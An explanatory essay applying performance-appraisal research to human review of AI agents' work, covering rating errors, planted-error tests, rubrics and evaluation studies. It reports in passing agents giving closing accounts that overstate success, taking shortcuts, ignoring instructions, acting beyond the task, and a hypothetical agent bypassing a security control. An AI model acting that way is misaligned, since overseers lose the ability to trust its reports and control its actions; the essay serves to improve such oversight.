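# How human managers misjudge the work of AI agents they supervise

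## What is judged when a person supervises an AI agent

Performance appraisal is observing someone's work, judging how good it is, and using that judgment to make decisions such as pay rises or dismissals. Psychologists have studied it for about a century, mostly by looking at how supervisors rate employees and where the ratings go wrong. Many supervisors now also judge the work of AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps and return finished work. The reviewer is the person who decides whether that work is good enough. The reviewer may be a manager checking budget documents, a developer looking over new code, or someone an AI company pays to score an agent's attempts so that the scores can guide the agent's training.

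The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that even the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes a language model directing its own steps and use of tools. The most useful definition for supervision is probably the one that Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) used to choose 17 developers to interview for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They counted software as an agent if it plans and acts on its own towards a user's goal, using tools and interacting with its environment. They excluded programs that only complete the line of code a developer is typing. An agent may open forty files, change six of them and send an email before it answers, so its supervisor has more to check than the single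 answer a chatbot gives.

Suppose a finance manager has an agent that prepares 200 budget reports a month for her company's departments and projects. For each report, the agent pulls the month's spending from the accounting system, compares it with the budget, searches invoices and emails for the cause of any large difference, and writes two pages of figures and commentary. The manager signs each report before it goes out. Suppose also that 20 of the 200 contain an error serious enough to mislead a reader, and that she does not know how many reports have such errors or which ones they are.

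### What the agent hands over

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from instruction to closing message. In the finance case, a run produces the budget report, which is the work product, and a trace, which is the step-by-step record of what the agent opened, searched, calculated and wrote. It ends with a final report, a short account in which the agent says that it reconciled all figures with the ledger and explained two large differences.

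These can conflict. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers who test agents, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run with the words "Your flight has been booked". The run succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. The finance manager is in the same position. The closing message says that the figures match the ledger, and the trace would show whether the agent ever opened the ledger, but she can only find out whether the figures are right by checking them against the ledger.

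The closing message is also by far the shortest thing to read. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes a test of 108 office and professional tasks, such as filing an expense claim that involves a reimbursement portal, an inbox and a bank account. The median task took a skilled person about 1.6 hours. An agent running on the model Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, each a single action such as a click, a search or a command. A reviewer who wants to know how such a run went has several hundred actions to look through.

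Supervising an agent involves more than judging its finished work. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents and asked them to draw how they supervised. From the drawings, they identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing things by hand, and updating the standing instructions that the agent will use next time. In online discussions, they also found developers handing some of the supervision to other agents. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed set limits before a run, planned jointly with the agent, watched it work, and reviewed the result afterwards. Appraisal, as the personnel literature uses the term, mainly covers the final review, though what a developer notices while watching is also evidence.

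### Three judgments and what they decide

A reviewer who clicks "approve" may be answering any of three questions, and they need different evidence.

| Question | What the reviewer has to look at | What the answer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Is this piece of work acceptable? | The work product, checked against its sources | Whether to sign it, correct it or send it back |
| Was this run well done? | The trace as well as the product | What feedback the agent gets, and what developers train it to do |
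| How good is this agent overall? | Many runs on the tasks that matter | How much it may do without asking, and whether to use this agent or another |

An agent can produce good work in a bad run. Suppose the finance agent cannot open one department's ledger, copies last month's figure, and the figure happens to be right. The report deserves approval, but the run deserves a low score because the same shortcut will produce a false number in any month when the figure changes. If a paid rater sees only the report and scores it highly, training the model on that score rewards the shortcut along with the result.

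An agent can also fail a test and still produce a good result. Anthropic describes a run in which its model Claude Opus 4.5, given a test problem about booking a flight, found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, although its solution was better for the customer than the one the test's designers had in mind.

A single piece of work is also weak evidence about the agent. In the invented case, 90% of the reports are sound. A far worse agent, with only 60% sound, would still produce a good report more often than not, so one good report is only 1.5 times as likely to come from the better agent as from the worse one (0.9 ÷ 0.6). An agent can also succeed often without being dependable. Anthropic calculates in its guide that an agent that succeeds in 75% of its runs will get three in a row right only about 42% of the time (0.75³). The second figure is closer to what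 matters to a manager who needs every department's report to be right.

Mistakes in some of these judgments do more harm than in others. If the manager signs one bad report, she misleads one department for a month. If she concludes that the agent is reliable and lets it send reports unsigned, all 20 bad ones go out every month. Mistaken scores in training have even wider effects, because training changes the model and every later copy carries the change. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of agents wears down their overseers' attention and skill, and that training on the overseers' feedback then reinforces the poor oversight.

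### A century of rating people

The rating scale for employees dates from around the First World War, when Walter Dill Scott, a psychologist at Northwestern University, devised a five-point scale on which bosses scored workers on traits such as appearance, loyalty, tact, energy and neatness. According to *The Whip and the Mirror*, a paper on Scott for the Business History Conference, he applied it to hundreds of army officers during the war, and it spread through American business in the 1920s and 1930s despite constant objections from trade unions. The scale gave bosses a way to assess qualities such as a shop assistant's tact, which they could not count as a foreman could count the bricks a man laid.

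For the next half century researchers mostly tried to build a better form. *Pay for Performance* (1991), a review of the field by the US National Research Council, describes the sequence. Early scales ran from "poor" to "excellent" with little guidance, and decades of studies found the resulting scores unreliable, too generous and bunched together. In 1963 psychologists introduced scales that tie each point to an example of good or bad conduct on the job. Others hid the scale from the rater and had someone else work out the score. The gains were small. In 1980 Frank Landy and James Farr, who had developed such scales themselves, called for a halt to research on formats, and attention moved to how raters think. As the Council put it, "the scale does not measure performance; people measure performance using scales". Research from that period suggests that supervisors turn what they see into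 a general impression of the person ("mature", "hard-working") and store the impression. When a form later asks about particular conduct, they may be reconstructing it from that impression.

From the late 1980s, another group of researchers argued that raters' motives distort ratings more than their memories do. *Getting Rid of Performance Ratings* (Adler, Campion and colleagues, 2016) presents both sides of a debate among psychologists and personnel managers over whether to abolish ratings. Those in favour of abolition argued that raters can mostly judge accurately but often have reasons not to. Pay is a likely reason, since 89% of companies in one survey the paper cites link it to the score. Defenders of ratings answered that organisations always evaluate performance somehow, even without a formal rating. That answer applies equally to agents, since somebody has to accept or reject their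 work.

This research produced names for the errors. Halo occurs when a general impression, or one striking quality, affects the scores for other qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920. Leniency is a reviewer's habit of scoring work higher than it deserves, and severity is the habit of scoring it lower. Recency is giving the latest work too much weight when judging a whole period.

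These errors are hard to prove in ratings of employees. Adler and colleagues note that if one supervisor gives her staff fours and fives and another gives his twos and threes, she may be lenient, he may be severe, or her staff may be better. Likewise, an employee who scores well on both planning and communication may have benefited from the halo effect or may be good at both.

### How an agent differs from an employee

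Part of that difficulty goes away with agents. An employee's supervisor sees only some of a year's work and relies on colleagues' reports for the rest. An agent's run leaves a record of nearly every action, and a company can give the same run to two supervisors. If one scores it five and the other scores it two, differences between their staff can't explain the gap. A company can also set an agent the same task again, which is hard to do with a person because they remember the first time.

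The record is hard to review. Mitchell and colleagues describe traces as dense, long, and scattered across components that can change or disappear. The written reasoning in them does not always reflect what drove the agent's actions. If each of the finance agent's runs takes 300 steps and the manager spends ten seconds on each step, one trace takes her 50 minutes and the month's 200 traces take about 167 hours, roughly a full working month. Reading only the reports, at ten minutes each, would still take 33 hours. Under this load, people who must keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them, a pattern researchers call approval fatigue. Checking already takes up a noticeable part of office life. Hale (2026), in *Workers are spending hours every week 'botsitting'*, reported on employees who get work done faster with AI and then have to go back over it.

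An agent's skills are also uneven, which misleads managers who are used to judging people. A supervisor who has seen an accountant untangle a difficult consolidation can reasonably trust him to copy a number correctly. That inference is much weaker for an agent. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes performance with "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error, where a small change in the wording, length or format of a request can turn success into failure. In the tests for *OSWorld 2.0*, tasks that people found easy were often hard for agents. The agents clicked and coded well, but they dropped constraints from the instructions, missed information that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. A reviewer impressed by the difficult parts will tend to look for errors in the wrong places.

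Those results come from models of mid-2026, and newer ones do better. On the same test, OpenAI reported 72.6% for its GPT-6 Astra against 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with the time per task falling from roughly 75 minutes to 40. An employee's abilities don't change that much over a weekend. When the finance manager gets a new version, some of what she learned about the old one no longer applies. Even if the new version scores higher on average, it may fail at the kind of report the old one got right. Anthropic advises teams to keep a set of tasks that the agent already passes and to run them again after each change to check that it still passes them.

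If five analysts split the 200 reports and one of them misunderstood how to treat prepaid rent, the mistake would affect about 40 reports. An agent that makes the same mistake may repeat it wherever prepaid rent occurs, because every run uses the same model and instructions. Runs do vary, so the error may appear in only some of those reports, and a reviewer who happens to open one without it learns little about the rest. However, a single corrected instruction applies to every later run.

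Finally, nobody can discipline an agent. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* that a company can reward, sanction, train or reassign an employee, while people remain responsible for an agent's mistakes, even in organisations that now list agents on their charts. One manager told them, "It's not like we're going to penalize the AI". Their example of an AI employee is an accounts-payable agent that matches invoices to purchase orders and may ask for missing documents unprompted, but cannot release a payment until a manager signs. The company adjusts how freely such an agent can act, rather than its pay or rank.

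The usual explanations for inaccurate ratings of employees probably apply only in part to AI agents. A supervisor may inflate an employee's score to avoid a quarrel or secure him a pay rise, but has no such reason to flatter an agent. She may still be lenient because sending a report back takes her time, or because she argued for buying the agent. But the claim that raters are able to judge and merely unwilling looks much weaker when the evidence runs to hundreds of steps and there is more work than anyone has time to review. Lack of ability and time is likely to be a larger part of the problem with agents than it was with staff.

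They become even larger when the agent does work that its reviewer could not have done. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI whose work they cannot fully check unaided, for instance by having a second AI system criticise the work, or by splitting a judgment into pieces small enough for a person to verify. The finance manager is not yet in that position, because she could redo any one of the 200 reports herself with an afternoon and access to the ledger.

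## Measuring how wrong a reviewer is

Suppose the finance manager adopts a new checklist and sends back 25 reports in a month instead of her usual 10. She may be catching more mistakes, or she may have become fussier about wording while missing as many mistakes as before. She can't tell which from her own records, because they contain only her verdicts. Similarly, if a company trains its reviewers and the average score they give drops from 8 to 7, they may have stopped being too generous or started being too harsh.

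Telling these apart requires a true score, which is the score the work deserves, established without relying on the reviewer being tested. Researchers usually get true scores either by asking experts to judge the work under better conditions than an ordinary reviewer has, or by putting known mistakes into the work themselves.

### Where true scores come from

In the 1970s the psychologist Walter Borman made videotapes of actors playing eight managers, each talking to a disgruntled employee, and eight recruiters, each interviewing a candidate. *Individual Differences Correlates of Accuracy in Evaluating Others' Performance Effectiveness* (Borman, 1979) describes the method. He first decided how good each performer should be on six or seven dimensions, such as building rapport, and the scripts followed those levels. Fourteen experts studied the scripts, watched the tapes and rated the performers,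 and he used their average ratings as the true scores. *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (Borman, 1977) reports that the experts agreed closely, with a median correlation of 0.97. Their averages also matched the intended levels well on most dimensions, with a median correlation of 0.91, though on one dimension the correlation was only 0.42.

Experts may share ordinary raters' preconceptions about which qualities go together, and averaging their ratings would not remove the resulting errors. Tallarigo (1988) discusses this objection in *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes*. He thought Borman's procedure kept the risk low because the experts knew the jobs and did not have to rate from memory.

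Reviewers may find it hard even to agree on the work of AI agents. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tested agents as office coworkers and found that an automated judge, given a list of checks, agreed with a human reviewer more often than two human reviewers agreed with each other. Expert consensus also takes a lot of time. At 50 minutes per trace, fourteen experts would spend nearly twelve hours in total on a single run of the finance agent.

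A planted error is a mistake that someone puts into work on purpose to see whether reviewers find it. With planted errors, we can be surer whether a reviewer missed something, because whoever changed a total in a budget report knows that the total is wrong. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of AI reviewing systems. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

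The same method works on human reviewers. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong mark and scored the experts by how far off their revised marks were.

The main weakness of planted errors is that they may not resemble natural ones. Litvak's first set was so easy that the AI models found nearly everything, and he had to make the errors subtler. Whoever plants the errors partly decides how good the reviewers will look. A result such as "she finds 60% of the errors" means little alone, but it is useful for comparing two reviewers, or two ways of reviewing, on the same errors. The mix of errors also affects the result. Litvak spread his evenly over many categories, though nobody knows how common each one is in real papers. A test for the finance manager should include omissions, such as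 a missing explanation for a large overspend, because agents tend to drop instructions and skip final checks.

### Counting the errors a reviewer finds

Suppose a colleague takes 200 old budget reports, checks them all against the ledger, and plants one serious mistake in each of 20. The manager reviews the batch and flags 25 reports, 12 of which contain a planted mistake.

- **Precision** is the share of her flags that are right: 12 ÷ 25 = 48%.
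- **Recall** is the share of the faulty reports that she flags: 12 ÷ 20 = 60%.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here comes to 53%.

Counting how often her verdict is right would be misleading. She is right about the 12 faulty reports she flagged and the 167 sound ones she passed, or 89.5% of the batch. A manager who approved all 200 without opening them would be right about 90% of them, but his recall would be zero and so, by convention, would his F1. F1 is also low for a manager who flags everything, at 18%, because recall is 100% but precision is only 10%.

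F1 gives missed errors and false alarms equal weight, but they are rarely equally bad. A false alarm makes the finance manager take a second look, while a missed error misleads a department for a month. She should probably watch recall most closely and use precision to see how many of her checks are wasted.

In an experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers in finance and personnel had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with errors built in. Those who were told that an AI tool had drafted the documents averaged 70% precision and 41% recall, so they missed more than half of the errors. Time pressure may partly explain these scores, though many managers also review under time pressure at work.

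Recall also gives a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer misses in ordinary work. If the manager finds 12 faulty reports in a real month, and her recall is also 60% in that month, there were probably about 20 faulty reports and she missed eight of them. Litvak proposes a similar correction for research papers, but points out that it fails for any kind of error that nobody catches. The estimate is also imprecise when the test is small. Finding 12 of 20 planted errors is consistent with a true recall from about 40% to nearly 80%.

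Precision is harder to measure than recall. The manager's 13 other flags count as false alarms only because her colleague had already checked those reports. Litvak had not checked his papers for flaws of their own, so he could not tell whether a system's other comments were mistaken, and he reports no precision. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which describes an AI checker for published AI papers, measures the two separately. For recall, the researchers injected 90 mistakes into 15 papers. For precision, they took 60 papers in which the checker had flagged a potentially substantive mistake and judged every flagged issue themselves. The precision figure therefore has the weaknesses of expert judgment again.

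### Four parts of a wrong score

Many reviewers give scores instead of looking for errors, and a score can be wrong in several ways. The psychologist Lee Cronbach separated these in an analysis whose best-known version he published in 1955. An earlier version appears in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (Cronbach, 1954). He was criticising studies that reduced a judge's accuracy to a single number, which mixed abilities that may have little to do with one another.

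Suppose two agents prepare budget reports and are scored on their figures and written commentary. Agent A is good at figures and poor at commentary, and agent B is better than A at commentary.

| | True scores (figures, commentary) | Reviewer X | Reviewer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 8, 4 | 9, 5 | 6, 6 |
| Agent B | 5, 7 | 6, 8 | 6, 6 |

Let *e* be the error in one score, meaning the reviewer's score minus the true one. Let *m* be the average of all the reviewer's errors, *r* the average error for one agent (a row of the table), and *c* the average error for one dimension, such as figures. Cronbach squared the errors so that high and low ones could not cancel out. The average squared error then splits exactly into four parts. (He added up over dimensions where the formulas below take averages, which changes all four parts by the same factor.)

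| Component | Formula | Reviewer X | Reviewer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | *m*² | 1 | 0 |
| Differential elevation | average of (*r* − *m*)² over agents | 0 | 0 |
| Stereotype accuracy | average of (*c* − *m*)² over dimensions | 0 | 0.25 |
| Differential accuracy | average of (*e* − *r* − *c* + *m*)² over all scores | 0 | 2.25 |
| Total | average of *e*² | 1 | 2.5 |

Despite the word "accuracy" in two of the names, all four components measure error, so zero is perfect.

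Reviewer X scores everything one point too high. All of X's error is elevation, so anyone who knows about it can correct the scores by subtracting a point. X is lenient, but still knows that agent A should do the figures and agent B the commentary.

Reviewer Y's average is exactly right, so Y shows no leniency. Y's errors are −2 and +2 for agent A, and +1 and −1 for agent B. For agent A's figures, *e* is −2, *r* is 0, *m* is 0, and *c* is −0.5 (the average of −2 and +1). That leaves −1.5, which gives 2.25 when squared. The other three scores also give 2.25. Nearly all of Y's error is differential accuracy, so Y's scores are useless for deciding which agent should do which work.

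### Which part matters for which decision

Whether X's leniency does harm depends on how the company uses the scores. The extra point makes no difference if the company uses them to divide work between the two agents. But if any report that scores 7 or more can go out unsigned, X will let through reports that deserve a 6. Elevation matters whenever a score has to meet a fixed threshold, including when the company decides whether to let an agent work without a signature.

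*Performance Ratings* (Dickinson, 1986), a paper for the US Air Force, matches the other components to decisions about employees, and most of these matches also apply to agents. Differential elevation shows whether a reviewer can tell who is better overall, which matters for promotions and, with agents, for choosing which one to buy or keep. Y's error here is zero, but only because both agents happen to deserve an average of 6. If one had deserved 9 on everything, Y would have missed that too.

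Stereotype accuracy is how well a reviewer judges the strengths and weaknesses of the group as a whole. A supervisor needs it to choose a training course for all her staff, and a company needs it to decide what to add to the instructions that all its agents share. If the agents' commentary is generally weak but reviewers think the problem is the figures, the company will add instructions about the figures instead of the commentary.

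Differential accuracy is how well a reviewer can tell what a particular agent does well and badly, so it matters for assigning tasks and giving feedback. Borman thought it was the only appropriate index in most situations, because researchers typically want to know who is better at what. That seems too narrow for supervising agents, where many decisions are about whether a piece of work is good enough to use.

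A reviewer who does well on one component may do badly on another. Among the eight people in Cronbach's small illustration, the one who was best at telling how others differed on particular questions was worst at telling who scored higher overall. That sample is too small to prove much, but *Relationship between observational accuracy and accuracy in evaluating performance* (1982) concluded from students' ratings of teachers that the types of accuracy are independent and no general ability underlies them. Skill also depends on the kind of work. When 146 students rated Borman's tapes, their differential accuracy in rating managers correlated only moderately (0.46) with their differential accuracy in rating recruiters. A company that has tested a reviewer on budget reports should not assume that she judges software equally well.

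### Why the usual signs of error mislead

True scores take work to obtain, so for decades researchers mostly looked for signs of error in the ratings themselves. The National Research Council notes that they assumed fewer such errors meant more accurate ratings. In *Rating the Ratings*, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) reviewed more than 20 articles from 1975 to 1977 and found that researchers calculated each sign in several ways. They most often identified leniency by an average above the midpoint of the scale. For halo, they looked at how strongly scores on different dimensions correlated, or how little those scores differed. They took scores that bunched together across employees as a sign of range restriction, a failure to tell people apart.

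Ratings that are high on average and correlated across dimensions may reflect good work. Saal and colleagues remark that employers select and train staff so that average performance will be above the midpoint of the scale.

Bunched scores can be sensible, though a supervisor might well think the reviewer is afraid to make distinctions. Cronbach showed that a judge with weak evidence makes smaller errors by treating people as nearly alike. A reviewer's scores for a group of agents might have the right average and correlate 0.4 with the true scores. If she spreads them as widely as the true scores, her average squared error is 1.2 times the variance of the true scores (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.4). Giving every agent the average score would reduce that to 1.0 times the variance. Spreading her scores 0.4 times as widely as the true ones would reduce it to 0.84, the lowest possible at that correlation.

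Ratings can also look healthy and be completely wrong. Suppose Reviewer Z gives agent A (4, 8) and agent B (7, 5), swapping each agent's two true scores. Z's overall average, spread of scores and correlation between the two dimensions all match those of the true scores, so none of the usual signs would reveal the error. Yet Z's average squared error is 10, four times that of Y, who gave everyone a 6.

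*Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (Murphy and Balzer, 1989) provides the best evidence on how often the signs mislead in practice. It pooled ten studies, with 1,096 participants in total, and correlated measures of halo, leniency and range restriction with Cronbach's four components of accuracy. The average correlation was 0.05, so the signs accounted for about a quarter of one per cent of the differences in accuracy. Even the 90th percentile of the correlations, corrected for unreliable measurement and restricted range, averaged only 0.11, so the low average does not appear to hide strong relationships in some of the studies. Murphy and Balzer found no conditions under which the signs worked better, and advised against using them as indirect indicators of accuracy.

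Some individual studies do find a relationship between halo and accuracy, but sometimes stronger halo goes with higher accuracy. In Tallarigo's experiment, raters whose ratings correlated more strongly across dimensions were less accurate on differential elevation but more accurate on the other three components of accuracy. He also measured how far each rater's correlations were from the true ones, and raters with larger gaps had lower stereotype accuracy and differential accuracy. This second measure behaves as a measure of error should, but calculating it requires the true scores. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, a later review, called for a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research.

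Comparing several reviewers on the same runs helps only a little. If one averages 8 and another 6, at least one has an elevation error, but the comparison doesn't show which one or reveal a bias that both share.

These findings count against any remedy that has only been shown to change how the ratings look. A rule that no more than a fifth of runs may receive the top score will lower a generous average and spread the scores out, whether or not the right runs get the top score. Training can have the same defect, and some courses have removed the signs of error while making ratings less accurate. The pooled studies concerned ratings of people, but X, Y and Z show that the problem is partly arithmetic, so there is little reason to expect ratings of agents to be an exception.

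A fairer trial of a remedy would randomly assign half the reviewers to use it, give everyone the same work with known true scores, and compare the results on whichever measure the decision depends on. For the finance manager's checklist, that measure is mainly recall. If reviewers with the checklist flag 25 reports instead of 10 but find no more of the 20 planted mistakes, the checklist has only given them 15 more sound reports to recheck.

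## Deciding what good work is before looking at it

The colleague who planted 20 mistakes in the finance manager's reports first had to decide what counts as a mistake. If he planted only wrong totals, she could find all 20 and still sign reports that blame an overspend on the wrong supplier. Her recall would be perfect, but the test would not cover checking explanations, which is a large part of her job.

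Psychologists use "criterion" to mean the standard of good work that a rating should measure. In *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias* (1950), Hubert Brogden and Erwin Taylor described several ways a measure of job performance can depart from that standard. Criterion contamination occurs when things that aren't part of good work affect a rating, as when a manager gives higher scores to reports with attractive charts that nobody uses. Criterion deficiency occurs when a rating misses part of good work, for example because the manager never checks the agent's explanations.

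Both faults weaken the correlation between scores and true quality. Suppose a report's quality is the sum of two things, the accuracy of its figures and the accuracy of its explanations, which vary independently and by the same amount. Polish varies just as much and is independent of both.

| What the reviewer's score adds up | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|
| Figures and explanations | 1.00 |
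| Figures, explanations and polish (contaminated) | 0.82 |
| Figures only (deficient) | 0.71 |
| Figures and polish (both faults) | 0.50 |

In the last row, each ingredient has a variance of 1. The score and the true quality each have a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1 because they have only the figures in common. Their correlation is therefore 1 ÷ (√2 × √2) = 0.5. Asking more reviewers doesn't help if they all like polish.

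Contamination can also reverse a decision. Suppose the company is choosing between two agents and tries each on 100 reports. Agent A gets 80 right and agent B gets 90 right. For style, the reviewer would give A 90 points out of 100 and B 50, but style should not count, because the company reformats every report before sending it. She believes that she is scoring accuracy alone. In fact style has a weight of 0.4 in her scores:

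- Agent A: 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 90 = 84
- Agent B: 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74

She chooses A, which makes twice as many mistakes. At 200 reports a month, her choice results in 20 extra faulty reports. Any weight above 0.2 would have put A ahead.

### When style passes for quality

The style of an AI system's answers affects how people judge their content. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and asked people to mark the errors (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, 2023). People reported fewer factual errors in the assertive answers than those answers contained.

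Length and formatting have a similar effect. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by having visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In 2024 its researchers revised the calculation so that a model's chance of winning a vote depends on both the difference in strength between the two models and the difference in their answers' style, which covers length, headings, bold type and lists. Length mattered far more than formatting. Some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers dropped in the ranking after this change.

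Those models are obsolete, but voters probably still have the same tastes. El Filali and Bedar (2026) still warn in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that such votes may favour verbosity or assertiveness over accuracy, though they did not measure the effect themselves.

A more recent study, *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used an AI judge to rate the reasoning in reviews of scientific papers on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge saw the reviews but not the papers. It gave 101 reviews from an AI system an average of 3.50 and 1,155 reviews by people an average of 2.86. The AI system's reviews were also longer. When the researchers adjusted for length and for the conference each review came from, the gap shrank from 0.65 points to 0.17, a fall of 74%. That percentage is rough because all the AI reviews came from a single source outside the three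 conferences, so the effect of the source can't be cleanly separated from the effect of AI authorship.

This kind of statistical correction would fix the choice between agents A and B if the company knew how much weight the reviewer gives to style. Subtracting 36 points from A and 20 from B leaves 48 and 54, which puts B ahead. But to estimate that weight, the company would need either true scores or equally accurate reports that differ in style. Length can also be a sign of quality. A report that explains three overspends will be longer than a report that explains one, and correcting for length would take away some of the credit the longer report earned. The company can also correct only for what it measures, and a confident tone is much harder to measure than a word count.

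Whether style contaminates a rating depends on the job. If department heads read the agent's commentary as written, clarity is part of good work, and a rating that ignores it is deficient. The company has to decide whether style counts before anyone starts scoring.

### Judging a run by how it turned out

Knowing how a task turned out can distort a manager's judgment of how well an agent worked. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this effect in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) by asking people to evaluate medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a physician decides to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. People rated the decision as better when the man lived than when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. The participants who were asked whether outcomes should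 affect such ratings said they should not, even though outcomes had affected their own.

Suppose the finance agent finds an invoice with an unclear date and moves it into the next month without asking anyone. The manager may call this sensible initiative if the department head later agrees, or reckless if he objects. The run deserves the same score either way, because the agent did the same thing on the same evidence and will probably do it again.

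Results can still help a manager judge an agent's work. Baron and Hershey's participants knew everything the physician knew, but a reviewer often doesn't know what information the agent had, and a bad result may alert her to a warning sign she overlooked in the trace. Over many runs, luck averages out and results become good evidence about the agent. For a single run, the manager can keep the result from biasing her judgment by scoring the trace before she learns whether the report was right. She won't have time to do this for all 200 reports, but she could do it for the few traces she reads closely.

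### Work that passes its tests

Software provides the best evidence on deficiency, because code usually has to meet two standards. Automated tests check whether it works, and then a maintainer, a developer responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it into the code that everyone uses. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, has compared the two.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the tests in 38% of its runs. The researchers then examined 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or poor documentation. The researchers guessed that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix each of the four, roughly a third of the average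 time the tasks had originally taken.

In a larger comparison, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three projects review 296 contributions by agents. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the contributions that passed the tests, some for poor style and others because the code broke something or did not solve the problem.

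Maintainers are also inconsistent, so METR resubmitted 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so that a rate of 34% counted as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rate averaged 24 points below their pass rate on the tests.

The gap could be larger or smaller in practice. METR told the maintainers that the agents' code had passed automated tests, so outcome bias may have made the maintainers more generous. But the agents had only one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can usually revise after feedback. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and today's models are much stronger. OpenAI has also retired SWE-bench Verified, the set of tests that METR used (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*).

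Newer evaluations score work by the maintainer's standard. For *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026), senior engineers wrote 60 tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. Of the requirements serious enough to fail an attempt, 54% concern something other than whether the code works, such as whether the model pointed out a risk that the request did not mention. The paper's examples of working code that nobody should release include a password manager that has every requested feature but displays the saved passwords in plain text. In November 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, met all the serious requirements in 52.2% of its attempts, up from 32.2% for Claude Fable 5.1. Models should do better on ordinary work, because the engineers built every task around a point where a leading model had failed.

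Some reported gaps between test results and finished work are less alarming than they look, because a low completion rate can come from ordinary failures adding up, even if the tests cover everything that matters. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a simulated software company in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments. If an assignment had five independent tests and an agent had a 63% chance of passing each, it would pass all five only about 10% of the time (0.63⁵).

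Automated tests can be contaminated by irrelevant requirements as well as deficient. *SWE-sweep* (2026), which collects bugs for agents to fix, rejected a test that required the exact wording of an error message, because an equally correct fix with different wording would fail. According to OpenAI, this happens because developers write such tests to check one particular change, not to define what any correct solution must do.

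A maintainer's acceptance is also an imperfect criterion. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to speed up slow code and found no sign that including a test made a fix more likely to be merged. Most of the merged tests would also have passed on the old, slow code, so passing them was not evidence that the fix had worked.

### Finished work done the wrong way

An agent can also complete a task in a way that its user would never have agreed to. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for complaints of this kind, excluding cases where the agent wasn't capable of the task. They found 6,623 and sorted them into 23 categories. The largest category, at 15.4%, was agents continuing to run without making progress. Agents ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0% of the complaints, departed from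 the agreed plan in 11.5%, did work outside the task in 7.5%, and took a consequential step without asking in 4.2%.

These figures show how much a rating of the finished product leaves out. For example, the budget report looks the same whether or not the finance agent bypassed a security control to reach a locked ledger. The figures don't measure how often each failure happens, because they come from Reddit users, many of them programmers, who post about what annoys them.

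Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. The more serious these users rated a kind of failure, the less noticeable they tended to expect it to be, with a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than did people who could only imagine it. The researchers attribute this to a general difference between learning about a risk from experience and learning about it from a description. Outcome bias might also contribute if most of the failures had ended harmlessly, but the survey did not measure that.

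A manager who writes her criteria from memory will probably leave out failures she has already seen. When the researchers in the survey asked users to recall a time an agent had let them down, only about half described a specific failure of this kind, and their answers covered just 14 of the 23 categories. After users read short scenarios, each of the 23 was recognised by at least one user from experience.

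### Writing the rubric

A rubric is a written list of what to check and how to score it. Personnel psychologists begin with a job analysis, a study of what a job involves and what distinguishes good work from bad. The finance manager would find out what department heads use the reports for and which past mistakes did the most damage. She would also decide what the agent must never do while doing the work. Old corrections and a ready-made list of failures, such as the 23 categories, can fill gaps in her memory.

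A manager should write the rubric before she sees the reports she will score with it. Otherwise she may read a fluent report, like it, and settle on standards that it happens to meet. One of the developers observed by Park and colleagues first gave the agent his conditions for acceptance, then checked how many of the matching tests passed, and only then tried the new feature by hand.

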